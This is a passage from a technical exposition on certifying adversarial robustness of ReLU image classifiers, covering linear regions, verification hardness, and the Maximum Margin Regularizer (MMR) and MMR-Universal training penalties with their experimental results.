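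Croce and colleagues nevertheless use d_D in training when it exceeds d_B. They call it a good proxy for the true distance because its denominator estimates how fast the gap changes near x. This heuristic is reasonable when neighbouring regions have similar slopes, but the slopes are not similar at (1, 0.5), and the proxy is infinite at (−0.5, 0.5).

The same problem affects gradient-based attacks. Suppose PGD starts at (1, 0.5) with radius 0.7 in the infinity norm. The gradient of the gap has no component along x₂, so each step moves the point only to the right. The attack ends at (1.7, 0.5), where the gap is 0.3, and finds no adversarial example. If it started at (−0.5, 0.5), it would not move at all.

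Starting from a random point in the ball helps. The ball covers x₂ from −0.2 to 1.2, so one seventh of it lies above x₂ = 1. There the gradient is (−1, −4), and the attack moves to the corner (1.7, 1.2) and succeeds. Ten independent random starts have about a 79% chance of finding the adversarial example. In an image with hundreds of pixels, the part of the ball with an informative gradient can be far smaller than one seventh.

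Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The network looks robust to attacks that follow the gradient, although adversarial examples exist nearby. Croce and colleagues note that other attacks later broke many proposed defences, and they take this as a reason to require proofs of robustness. A low success rate for PGD on a network trained with a gradient penalty is therefore weak evidence of robustness, unless a verifier or a different type of attack supports it.

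### The size of regions in ordinarily trained networks

None of this would matter much if the regions were larger than the perturbations of interest. In ordinarily trained networks they are smaller by orders of magnitude. Lee and colleagues trained a fully connected MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 300 neurons each, without any special penalty. It reached 98% accuracy. They then computed the region distance at all 10,000 test images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

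| Share of test images at or below the value | Region distance, 2-norm | Region distance, 1-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0003 | 0.0022 |
| 50% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 |
| 75% | 0.0013 | 0.0106 |
| 100% | 0.0091 | 0.0866 |

A typical radius for testing 2-norm robustness on MNIST is 0.3. The median region distance is 500 times smaller, and even the largest is about 33 times smaller. MNIST stores each pixel as one of 256 grey levels, so two different images are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart in the 2-norm. For more than three quarters of the test images, the ball where the local formula provably holds therefore contains no other image that MNIST's format can represent.

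No two of the 10,000 test images shared a region. Merging neighbouring regions with the same affine function would not have put any two images in the same region, because the network had a different matrix of score gradients at every image. Regions were also small in a recurrent network that Lee and colleagues trained to identify speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. Its median 2-norm region distance was 0.00006, though those inputs are scaled differently from images.

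Because these distances are so short, ordinary training rarely produces the exact case of the region theorem. The distances are also roughly what theory predicts. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that in networks with randomly initialized weights and biases, the average distance to the nearest region boundary scales like the inverse of the number of neurons.

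A short calculation shows where the inverse comes from and what it assumes. The region distance in the 2-norm is the smallest of the ratios |z_j| / ‖v_j‖₂, with z_j the input of neuron j at x. The neuron's own bias shifts z_j but has no effect on v_j. Make two assumptions about each neuron:

- Whatever values the other parameters take, the probability density of its bias never exceeds β.
- The average length of its gradient v_j is at most G.

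The ratio for neuron j is below t only if the bias falls into an interval of length 2t‖v_j‖₂, which has probability at most 2tβG. With N neurons, the probability that any ratio is below t is at most 2tβGN. This bound is one half for t = 1/(4βGN), so the average region distance is at least t/2 = 1/(8βGN).

The argument assumes that the density of the biases is bounded, so it does not apply when all biases start at zero, which is a common choice. The result is also only a lower bound. It rules out regions that shrink exponentially as neurons are added, which the worst-case count of 2^N activation patterns might suggest, but it does not prove that the regions are small. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) restates the theorem with an upper bound as well, although the inequality it prints is the lower bound. The evidence for an upper bound is experimental. According to the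 same paper, Hanin and Rolnick measured constants close to 1 throughout training.

The network of Lee and colleagues has 1,200 hidden neurons, so a rough estimate of its region distance is 1/1,200, or about 0.0008, which is close to the measured median of 0.0006. The agreement is partly luck, since the constant depends on the scale of the inputs and the theorem concerns an average, not a median. Still, if the region distance is roughly 1/N, a distance of 0.3 would require a network of about three neurons. Larger networks have smaller region distances, unless training counteracts this.

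### Why exact verification is hard

With regions this small, a ball of realistic radius usually overlaps many of them. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions a straight line crosses at initialization grows only linearly with the number of neurons, N, so one could follow a single direction from region to region and find the first tie exactly. In the full input space, the expected number of regions grows much faster. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives their upper bound, which is proportional to N raised to the power of the input dimension once N exceeds that dimension. For an MNIST image, the exponent is 784.

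Finding the smallest score gap within one region is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently, because the part of the region inside an infinity-norm ball is a polytope and the gap is affine there. Only unstable neurons add regions, and m of them allow at most 2^m activation patterns within the ball. At (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.7, x₁ stays between 0.3 and 1.7, so the first neuron stays on and only the second is unstable. Two linear programs therefore cover the ball. Their minima are 0.3 and −0.5, and the negative one means that a perturbation within the ball can change the prediction. Fifty unstable neurons could require 2^50 linear programs, or about 10^15.

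A better algorithm might avoid most of these cases, but complexity theory limits the possible improvement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

One half of the proof is simple, since a forward pass is enough to check a proposed input. The other half translates 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values of the three terms in a clause, with 1 − x standing for "not x". Then

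1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Adding these values over all clauses gives the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula holds.

A network's inputs are continuous, so the construction must also exclude values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues add a small gadget to do this, but as printed it still allows 0.5. An easy fix is to require that x − ReLU(2x − 1) equal zero. For x between 0 and 1, this expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

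These pieces also show that robustness is a hard case of the general question. Define a score gap with one term per clause and one per variable:

g(x) = Σ over clauses of ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) + Σ over variables of [x_j − ReLU(2x_j − 1)].

Let x range over the unit cube, which is the infinity-norm ball of radius 0.5 around the cube's centre. The gap is positive at the centre, never negative in the cube, and zero exactly at the corners that satisfy the formula. The classifier needs only one hidden layer, and if a tie counts as a change of class, as in the region theorem, it is robust on this ball if and only if the formula has no solution.

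The regions cause the difficulty here. With n variables, the neurons ReLU(2x_j − 1) cut the cube into 2^n smaller cubes, each containing one corner of the original, which represents one assignment of true and false to the variables. Checking any given corner takes a single forward pass, but it is hard to know which corner to check.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and practical networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method for linear programming. It lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then adjusts variables to fix the violation. It splits a ReLU into an on case and an off case only when necessary, so many ReLUs are never split.

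Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved several properties, including robustness around certain inputs. Earlier methods handled only networks about a tenth as large, or considered only inputs for which every ReLU keeps its state, which means staying inside one region. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out, Reluplex can still end up checking exponentially many cases.

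In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) describe in algebraic terms how robustness can be easy to verify within each region but hard to verify for the whole network. They measure difficulty by the Euclidean distance degree, which is the number of points on a decision boundary, including complex ones, at which the distance from a typical input is stationary. These points are the candidates for the nearest point on the boundary.

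If a network's activation function raises its input to a power, the decision boundary is curved, and even one smooth piece can have a high degree. For a network with four inputs, one hidden layer of four neurons and a cubic activation, the degree is generically 45. In a ReLU network, each region contains at most one flat piece of the decision boundary. The hyperplane through that piece has degree 1, because the foot of the perpendicular is the only candidate for the nearest point. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of relevant regions and how their pieces of the boundary fit together.

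Alexandr and colleagues add that in a ReLU network, the nearest point on the decision boundary changes character only when it jumps from one flat piece to another or reaches an edge where pieces meet. Such a jump occurs in the four-region network as the input moves right from (1, 0.5) along the line x₂ = 0.5. At first, the nearest point in the 2-norm lies on the slanted piece of the decision boundary, in the upper right region. When x₁ passes about 1.36, the nearest point jumps to the vertical piece x₁ = 2, and after that the local formula gives the correct distance, 2 − x₁. The region theorem guarantees this only from x₁ = 1.5, where d_D no longer exceeds d_B.

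## The Maximum Margin Regularizer

The region theorem gives a useful guarantee only where d_B and d_D are both large, and ordinary training leaves d_B far too small. In 2019 Croce and colleagues proposed to enlarge both distances during training. Their Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR) is a penalty that they compute at every training point x and add to the classification loss:

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D).

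The positive numbers γ_B and γ_D are target distances. The region term equals 1 when x lies on a region boundary, decreases linearly as d_B grows, and is zero once d_B reaches γ_B. The decision term depends on d_D and γ_D in the same way. A point that has reached both targets adds nothing to the loss, so only points still too close to a boundary affect the weights.

A large distance to the decision boundary is good only if the point is on the correct side. Croce and colleagues therefore measure the score gap from the true label during training, which makes d_D negative for a misclassified point. The decision term for that point is then greater than 1, however large γ_D is. If d_D were unsigned, an optimizer could remove the penalty on a misclassified point by increasing its distance from the boundary on the wrong side.

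### The penalty in the four-region network

The network with the score gap g = 2 − ReLU(x₁) − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 1) shows what the penalty responds to. With γ_B = γ_D = 1, and the same correct class everywhere, four points give these values in every p-norm:

| Point | d_B | Signed d_D | Region term | Decision term | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
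| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | infinite | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The gradient is zero at (−0.5, 0.5), so a gradient penalty has no effect there, even if the network is very steep beyond the line x₂ = 1. MMR is 0.5 at the same point because region boundaries are nearby.

If the second neuron becomes ReLU(x₂ − c) and its weight 4 becomes k, the penalty at (1, 0.5) is 1.5 − c for c between 1 and 1.5, and it does not depend on k. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore raises c, which moves the region boundary upward, away from the data point. It leaves k unchanged, so the region beyond the boundary stays steep. At c = 1.5 the penalty is zero and both d_B and d_D equal 1, so by the region theorem the distance to the nearest adversarial example is exactly 1, whatever the value of k.

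An optimizer cannot lower the penalty just by rescaling the network. If it multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten, the neuron's input and the gradient of that input both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. The same holds for the score gap and its gradient.

The decision term resembles a loss that Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues had proposed for general neural networks in 2018, though they did not derive theirs from a robustness guarantee. They combined it with a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the hidden layers, and this penalty is unrelated to region boundaries.

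### The training procedure

The formula above involves only the nearest region boundary and the nearest decision boundary. In practice, Croce and colleagues average over several hyperplanes. Let d_B^i be the distance from x to the i-th closest of the hyperplanes where a hidden neuron's local affine formula is zero, and let d_D^i be the i-th smallest signed distance to a decision hyperplane. The penalty becomes

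(1/k_B) Σ_{i ≤ k_B} max(0, 1 − d_B^i/γ_B) + (1/k_D) Σ_{i ≤ k_D} max(0, 1 − d_D^i/γ_D).

The point (1, 0.5) is at distances 0.5 and 1 from the two region boundaries. With k_B = 2, the region term is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

Averaging speeds up training because each update moves many hyperplanes. Croce and Hein add that it changes the neighbouring regions, which matters when a verifier has to check regions beyond the one that contains x. But averaging is less closely tied to the theorem, because only the nearest hyperplane is certain to touch the region. For the others, the penalty is a heuristic.

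The full objective is the average cross-entropy plus λ times the average penalty. Croce and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and changed two settings along the way:

- They lowered k_B linearly from 10% to 2% of the hidden neurons, or from about 102 to 20 in a network with 1,024. Towards the end, only the closest hyperplanes of each training point still counted. They set k_D to the number of classes.
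- They raised λ linearly from a tenth of its final value to the full value during the first ten epochs.

Both schedules made training more stable. The final λ and the two targets were chosen by grid search for each dataset and architecture. The best values of γ_B and γ_D were equal, and usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius ε later used to test robustness. A target above ε makes sense because the penalty is traded off against the cross-entropy, so many points will not reach the target. A γ_D smaller than γ_B would put more weight on large regions and produce more inputs for which the theorem gives the exact distance.

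Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) also combined MMR with adversarial training by replacing half of each batch with adversarial examples generated by PGD. For the convolutional MNIST network trained this way and tested at ε = 0.1, their released code sets λ to 0.5 and both targets to 0.2.

The optimizer requires the derivative of each distance with respect to the weights. A small change in the weights almost never changes the activation pattern at x, so the matrices Σ can be treated as constants, and each distance depends on the weights only through V and a. Computing V takes the most computation because it has one row per neuron and one column per input coordinate. In a fully connected network with n neurons in each layer and m inputs, processing an image takes about n² multiplications per layer, while computing V takes about n²m per layer. The factor m is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for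 CIFAR-10.

*Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) compares the computation MMR requires with that of other methods. For L layers, MMR needs on the order of Ln²m operations. The leading certified method of the time, published by Wong and Kolter in 2018, uses linear relaxation to bound the worst-case loss on the ball and trains the network on that bound. It needs on the order of L²n³ operations. By this rough count, MMR needs fewer operations whenever the network has more hidden neurons than inputs. Adding PGD to MMR makes little difference to the total.

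### The main experiment

Croce and colleagues tested MMR on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They used a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, except on CIFAR-10, which such networks classify poorly. They also used a small convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, Wong and Kolter's method, MMR, and MMR combined with adversarial training.

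The evaluation for perturbations bounded in the infinity norm used the first 1,000 test images. The lower bound on robust test error combines the adversarial examples found by PGD, by an attack that searches linear regions, and by the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues. For the upper bound, an image counts as safe if either the solver or Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation proves that it is. The solver ran for at most two minutes per image.

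These are the results for the CNNs, in percent. Each cell gives the error on unperturbed images, then the lower and upper bounds on robust test error:

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Traffic signs, ε = 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91 / 74.0 / 100 | 9.50 / 96.0 / 100 | 7.11 / 63.0 / 99.5 | 24.63 / 91.0 / 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.82 / 3.0 / 100 | 11.54 / 21.5 / 73.0 | 6.84 / 29.5 / 81.0 | 27.04 / 52.5 / 88.5 |
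| Wong and Kolter | 1.26 / 4.4 / 4.4 | 21.73 / 32.4 / 32.4 | 15.56 / 36.1 / 36.6 | 38.91 / 46.6 / 48.0 |
| MMR | 1.65 / 6.0 / 6.0 | 14.52 / 33.2 / 33.6 | 13.31 / 49.5 / 49.6 | 34.61 / 57.5 / 61.0 |
| MMR and adversarial | 1.19 / 3.6 / 3.6 | 14.50 / 26.6 / 30.7 | 14.88 / 38.3 / 38.4 | 35.38 / 47.9 / 54.2 |

On MNIST, adding MMR to adversarial training lowered the certified upper bound on robust error from 100% to 3.6%. The lower bound was also 3.6%, so the robust test error on these images is known exactly. A loss that directly penalizes unstable neurons had reached a certified robust error of 5.7% with the same architecture.

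These results show that MMR makes robustness much easier to prove, but not that it makes networks more robust than adversarial training does. The lower bounds for adversarial training alone are below those for the combination: 3.0% against 3.6% on MNIST, 21.5% against 26.6% on Fashion-MNIST, and 29.5% against 38.3% on traffic signs.

Croce and colleagues judge the combination better overall than Wong and Kolter's method in the infinity norm. This holds for accuracy on unperturbed images, where the combination had the lower error in all seven comparisons (four CNNs and three one-layer networks). Its certified robust error was lower in only two, the CNNs for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the MNIST difference, 3.6% against 4.4%, amounts to eight images out of 1,000. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's method had a certified error of 48.0% against the combination's 54.2%, but it misclassified 38.9%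 of unperturbed images against 35.4%. The choice between the two depends on how much accuracy on unperturbed images one will give up for certified robustness.

In the 2-norm, Wong and Kolter's method had the lower certified error in six of seven comparisons, though the gap varied widely between networks. On the Fashion-MNIST CNN at radius 0.3, its certified error was 21.7%, compared with 39.1% for MMR with adversarial training. The exception was the traffic-sign CNN, where its error was higher, at 34.7% against 33.2%. The mixed-integer solver timed out on nearly every image in this norm, so Croce and colleagues relied on linear relaxation alone. This favours Wong and Kolter's method, which directly minimizes a loss based on that relaxation during training.

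The same evaluation included an older penalty by Hein and Andriushchenko on the gradients of the score gaps at the training points, which takes no account of region boundaries. For one-layer MNIST networks at a 2-norm radius of 0.3, the certified errors were:

| Training | Certified robust error |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 16.9% |
| MMR | 8.8% |
| Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient penalty | 7.2% |
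| MMR and adversarial | 6.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 5.2% |

A gradient penalty can miss a steep region next to the data, as the four-region network shows, but in this experiment it did better than MMR on its own. Enlarging the regions is evidently not the only way to make a shallow network verifiable.

### What the region term adds

To test whether the region term was necessary, Croce and colleagues trained a second set of networks with the decision term alone. For pairs of networks with similar error on unperturbed images, they estimated the average 2-norm distance from a test image to the nearest adversarial example. Wong and Kolter's relaxation gave the lower bounds and the Carlini–Wagner attack gave the upper bounds, except where the region theorem gave the exact distance. The experiments used both the one-layer network and a network with ten hidden layers and the same total of 1,024 neurons.

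| Dataset and hidden layers | Full MMR, lower bound | Full MMR, upper bound | Decision term only, lower bound | Decision term only, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.15 |

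The region term raised the lower bound in every case, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 with one hidden layer and 2.4 to 5.3 with ten. The upper bounds rose in some cases and fell in others. For the traffic signs, the lower bound with full MMR is above the upper bound with the decision term alone, so the region term certainly made those networks more robust on average. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the ranges overlap, so the region term may only have made robustness easier to verify, without increasing it. Five of the six networks with full MMR also made more errors on unperturbed images than their counterparts. The largest relative difference was for the one-layer MNIST network, which had an error rate of 1.51% against 0.93%.

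A further experiment timed the mixed-integer solver on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1 in the infinity norm. The networks were CNNs with both targets at 0.15 and different values of λ. For the ordinary network, with λ = 0, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes and certified at most 1% of the images. For the networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled between 99.3% and 100% of the images.

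The measured speed-up is therefore between about 25-fold and 57-fold, but the true speed-up must be larger because the solver had a time limit. The limit was two minutes per image, or 2,000 minutes for 1,000 images, so the solver was timing out on nearly every image for the ordinary network. Verification became faster as λ rose to 2, then slowed down at λ = 3. Croce and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the network becoming less robust.

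### Exact distances and the Carlini–Wagner attack

MMR made the exact case of the region theorem, d_D ≤ d_B, much more common in some networks and hardly at all in others. These are the shares of test images with an exact 2-norm distance after training with MMR:

| Dataset | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.97% | 94.86% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.22% | 9.90% | 0.09% |
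| MNIST | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

(The 12,596 traffic-sign images in the comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack are 99.73% of the test set, slightly fewer than the table gives.)

The number of neurons may contribute to the failure on CNNs, because region distances tend to shrink as neurons are added. If each convolution halves the width and height of an MNIST image, the CNN has 14 × 14 × 16 + 7 × 7 × 32 + 100 = 4,804 hidden neurons, almost five times as many as the fully connected networks. Depth alone does not explain the failure, since the networks with ten hidden layers did nearly as well as those with one.

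Because they had the exact distances for the one-layer traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues could compare the Carlini–Wagner attack against them. The attack overestimated the distance by at least 20% on 1,145 images, about half of those where it overestimated by at least 10%. It did so even with its original settings of 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 optimizer iterations. Measuring robustness by this attack alone would have overstated it for many of these images.

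Comparing lower bounds with the same exact distances shows how tight the bounds are. Wong and Kolter's relaxation came very close on the traffic signs, where the exact distance was on average 0.59% larger than the bound for the one-layer network and 0.66% larger for the deeper one. The differences were 6.53% and 7.27% on Fashion-MNIST, and 14.11% for the one-layer MNIST network.

This is an easy test for the relaxation. The theorem gives an exact distance only when no permitted perturbation up to that distance makes a neuron switch, and a relaxation loses precision only at neurons that can switch. The good agreement on these images is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the others, and the exact distances do not help evaluate attacks or bounds on the CNNs.

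### A weak certificate and a strong effect on other verifiers

The region theorem motivated MMR, but it produced none of the certified errors in the main experiment. Croce and colleagues reserved its guarantee for a separate comparison on fully connected networks, in which they averaged the certified 2-norm radius over test images:

| Dataset and hidden layers, trained with MMR | Region theorem | With up to five neighbouring regions | Linear relaxation |
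|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They describe the gap as not too large, which fits the traffic sign results, but on the one-layer MNIST network the relaxation certifies a radius three times as large as the theorem does. Still, 0.22 is large compared with the region distances of ordinary networks. The median distance was 0.0006 in the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, although that network had a different architecture. Plots of a two-dimensional slice through three MNIST images also show larger regions after training with MMR.

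Linear relaxation certifies more because it can tolerate neurons that switch. Take the point (1, 0.5) in the four-region network again. The region theorem guarantees robustness only up to d_B = 0.5. On the 2-norm ball of radius 0.6, the first neuron stays on, and the input of the second, x₂ − 1, ranges from −1.1 to 0.1. Over this range, ReLU(x₂ − 1) is never above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, which is (x₂ + 0.1)/12. The score gap on the ball is therefore at least

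2 − x₁ − (x₂ + 0.1)/3.

This expression is affine, equals 0.8 at (1, 0.5), and has a gradient of length 1.054, so on the ball it is never below 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.054 ≈ 0.17. The network is therefore robust at radius 0.6, even though a neuron can switch. The same calculation proves robustness up to a radius of about 0.645. A mixed-integer solver needs only one binary variable here and can find the true distance of 0.73.

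A single close hyperplane makes the region certificate small, because d_B is a minimum over all hidden neurons. The other verifiers depend more on how many hyperplanes are close. Suppose ten of 1,024 neurons can switch inside the ball. The region theorem then cannot certify that ball, but a solver has to check at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of states, and a relaxation is loose at only ten neurons. If hundreds of neurons can switch, the solver may never finish and the relaxation may prove nothing. MMR can therefore help a verifier greatly without making the region as large as the ball, and the version that averages over many hyperplanes is better for this purpose than the original formula.

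This also answers Liu and colleagues' objection that certificates from linear regions are trivial in practice because the polytopes are "very small even for robust models". The objection is too sweeping for the fully connected networks in the table, but it is consistent with the CNN results, which include almost no exact distances. Croce and colleagues stress that many verifiers work well only if most neurons keep their state under small perturbations, and they present the region term as a way to achieve this. Croce and Hein make the stronger claim that the effectiveness of established verifiers depends mostly on how many neurons keep their state within the ball, and that this is almost equivalent to having the hyperplanes far from x.

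The word "almost" is necessary because of the deeper layers. A first-layer neuron can switch within distance ε exactly when its hyperplane is that close. A deeper neuron may switch within that distance even if its local hyperplane is farther away, because other neurons may change state first. MMR does not account for this effect, unlike methods that bound each neuron's input over the whole ball.

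The benefit also depends on the verifier. Liu and colleagues downloaded the released MNIST CNNs for MMR and for Wong and Kolter's method, and trained an adversarial one themselves. They tested these networks at ε = 0.1 in the infinity norm with three verifiers. Interval bounds, the crudest of the three, record only a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. The certified errors were:

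| Verifier | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter | MMR and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear relaxation | 91.91% | 4.44% | 9.49% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100% | 4.40% | 3.60% |

With linear relaxation alone, the network trained with MMR has more than twice the certified error of Wong and Kolter's. It does better only with the exact solver. MMR left few enough unstable neurons for the solver to work through, but too many for the relaxation to match the solver's result.

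Stable neurons may not fully explain the easier verification. In the MNIST CNN, MMR also made the filters of both convolutional layers sparse, with most weights close to zero, while the other training methods did not keep the second layer sparse. Croce and colleagues suspect that this sparsity helps produce tight relaxation bounds and fast solver runs. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that the parameters of the network trained with MMR and adversarial examples had a Euclidean norm of 38.4, compared with 18.1 for Wong and Kolter's network. They take a larger norm as a sign that a network has kept more of its capacity to fit the data, which would be consistent with the MMR-trained network's lower error on unperturbed images.

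## One region penalty for all perturbation norms

MMR enlarges distances in one norm, chosen before training, but an attacker can use a different norm. Croce and Hein showed that a network certified in one norm may have no guarantee in another, and they extended MMR to cover every p-norm with p ≥ 1 at once.

One example is an MNIST CNN trained with Wong and Kolter's method for the infinity norm. Its certified error is 4.4% at radius 0.1 in that norm, but 100% at radius 0.3 in the 2-norm and at radius 1 in the 1-norm. Attacks succeed on only 2.8% of the images in the 2-norm and 3.6% in the 1-norm, so the network may well be robust there, but the verifier cannot prove it. On traffic signs, the same method produced a network that is vulnerable in the 1-norm. Its certified error is 36.6% at radius 4/255 in the infinity norm, but 1-norm attacks of radius 3 fool it on 87.8% of the images.

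### Balls that do not contain each other

A certificate for one ball also covers any smaller ball inside it. In d dimensions, the 1-norm ball of radius ε₁ and the infinity-norm ball of radius ε_∞ each stick out of the other when

ε_∞ < ε₁ < dε_∞.

MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a 1-norm radius of 1 and an infinity-norm radius of 0.1 easily satisfy this condition. The 1-norm ball allows a change of 1 to a single pixel, ten times the infinity-norm limit. The infinity-norm ball allows a change of 0.1 to every pixel, which adds up to a 1-norm of 78.4.

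Croce and Hein checked whether the difference matters for actual attacks. They attacked ordinarily trained networks on four datasets and found that none of the 1-norm adversarial examples lay in the infinity-norm ball, and none of the infinity-norm examples lay in the 1-norm ball. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all the 2-norm examples did lie in the infinity-norm ball. But the networks trained for provable infinity-norm robustness on these two datasets still had certified errors of at least 99% in the 2-norm, so covering the examples an attack finds is evidently much easier than covering the whole 2-norm ball.

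### The convex hull of two balls

If an affine classifier assigns the same class to every point of both balls, it also assigns that class to every point of their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them both. This is because each side of a decision hyperplane is a half-space, and half-spaces are convex. In high dimensions, the hull can contain much larger intermediate balls than the union of the two balls can.

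The size of these balls follows from the dual norm. If the centre is at the origin, the p-norm distance from it to a hyperplane v·z = 1 is 1/‖v‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the p-norm. The hyperplane therefore stays out of the interior of the 1-norm ball if no entry of v exceeds 1/ε₁ in absolute value, and out of the interior of the infinity-norm ball if the absolute values of the entries add up to at most 1/ε_∞. The closest hyperplane in the p-norm that meets both conditions is the one with the largest ‖v‖_q.

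To make ‖v‖_q as large as possible, concentrate the permitted total in as few entries as possible. Let k be the whole part of ε₁/ε_∞ and α its fractional part. Then v has k entries equal to 1/ε₁, one entry equal to α/ε₁, and zeros elsewhere. The largest p-norm ball inside the hull therefore has the radius

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε_∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q).

Croce and Hein prove this formula by examining the faces of the hull, and they arrive at the same v. For the union alone, they find that the largest p-norm ball has the radius

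(ε_∞^p + (ε₁ − ε_∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

With ε₁ = 1 and ε_∞ = 0.1, the ratio ε₁/ε_∞ is 10 and α is 0, so the hull contains a 2-norm ball of radius 1/√10 ≈ 0.316. In 784 dimensions, the union contains a 2-norm ball of radius only √(0.01 + 0.81/783) ≈ 0.105, slightly more than ε_∞.

The nearest point outside the union, which limits its radius, changes one pixel by 0.1 and the other 783 by about 0.001 each. The corresponding point for the hull changes ten pixels by 0.1 each and leaves the rest alone. The first point lies well inside the hull, so an affine classifier that assigns the same class throughout both balls cannot change its class there.

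The hull's radius does not depend on the dimension d, whereas the union's radius shrinks towards ε_∞ as d grows. In the 2-norm, the hull's radius exceeds the union's by the largest factor when ε₁/ε_∞ is about √d. This factor is about 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10. The hull's 2-norm radius is approximately √(ε₁ε_∞).

### Why both balls must lie in one region

The argument requires a flat decision boundary, but a ReLU network's boundary can bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The argument can fail, for example, in the four-region network when the second class is correct. The score gap is then ReLU(x₁) + 4 ReLU(x₂ − 1) − 2, which equals 3 at the point (3, 1.5).

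The decision boundary has a corner at (2, 1), and no other point on it is closer to (3, 1.5) in any of the three usual norms. The corner is 1.5 away in the 1-norm and 1 away in the infinity norm, so the class is constant inside the two balls with these radii. Their convex hull contains a 2-norm ball of radius 1.34, but the corner is only 1.12 away in the 2-norm. The hull formula fails because both balls cross the region boundary x₂ = 1, where the decision boundary bends. The union formula holds for any classifier and gives the correct radius, 1.12.

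Croce and Hein therefore apply the hull to the hyperplanes of a single region. For a correctly classified x, let ρ₁ be the smaller of d_B and d_D in the 1-norm, and let ρ_∞ be the smaller in the infinity norm. No region hyperplane or predicted decision hyperplane crosses the interior of the 1-norm ball of radius ρ₁ or the infinity-norm ball of radius ρ_∞ around x. Both balls lie on the same side of each hyperplane, so their convex hull does too. Replacing ε₁ and ε_∞ with ρ₁ and ρ_∞ in the hull formula gives a p-norm radius within which x is robust, for every p between 1 and infinity.

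For a particular p, computing d_B and d_D directly in that norm and applying the region theorem gives a guarantee at least as large as the hull's. The hull is instead useful in training, because large distances in the two extreme norms ensure large distances in all the others.

### MMR-Universal and its results

The resulting penalty, MMR-Universal, is the sum of an MMR penalty in the 1-norm and one in the infinity norm. With K classes, it is

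Σ over p ∈ {1, ∞} of λ_p [ (1/k_B) Σ_{i ≤ k_B} max(0, 1 − d_{B,p}^i/γ_p) + (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{i ≤ K−1} max(0, 1 − d_{D,p}^i/γ_p) ].

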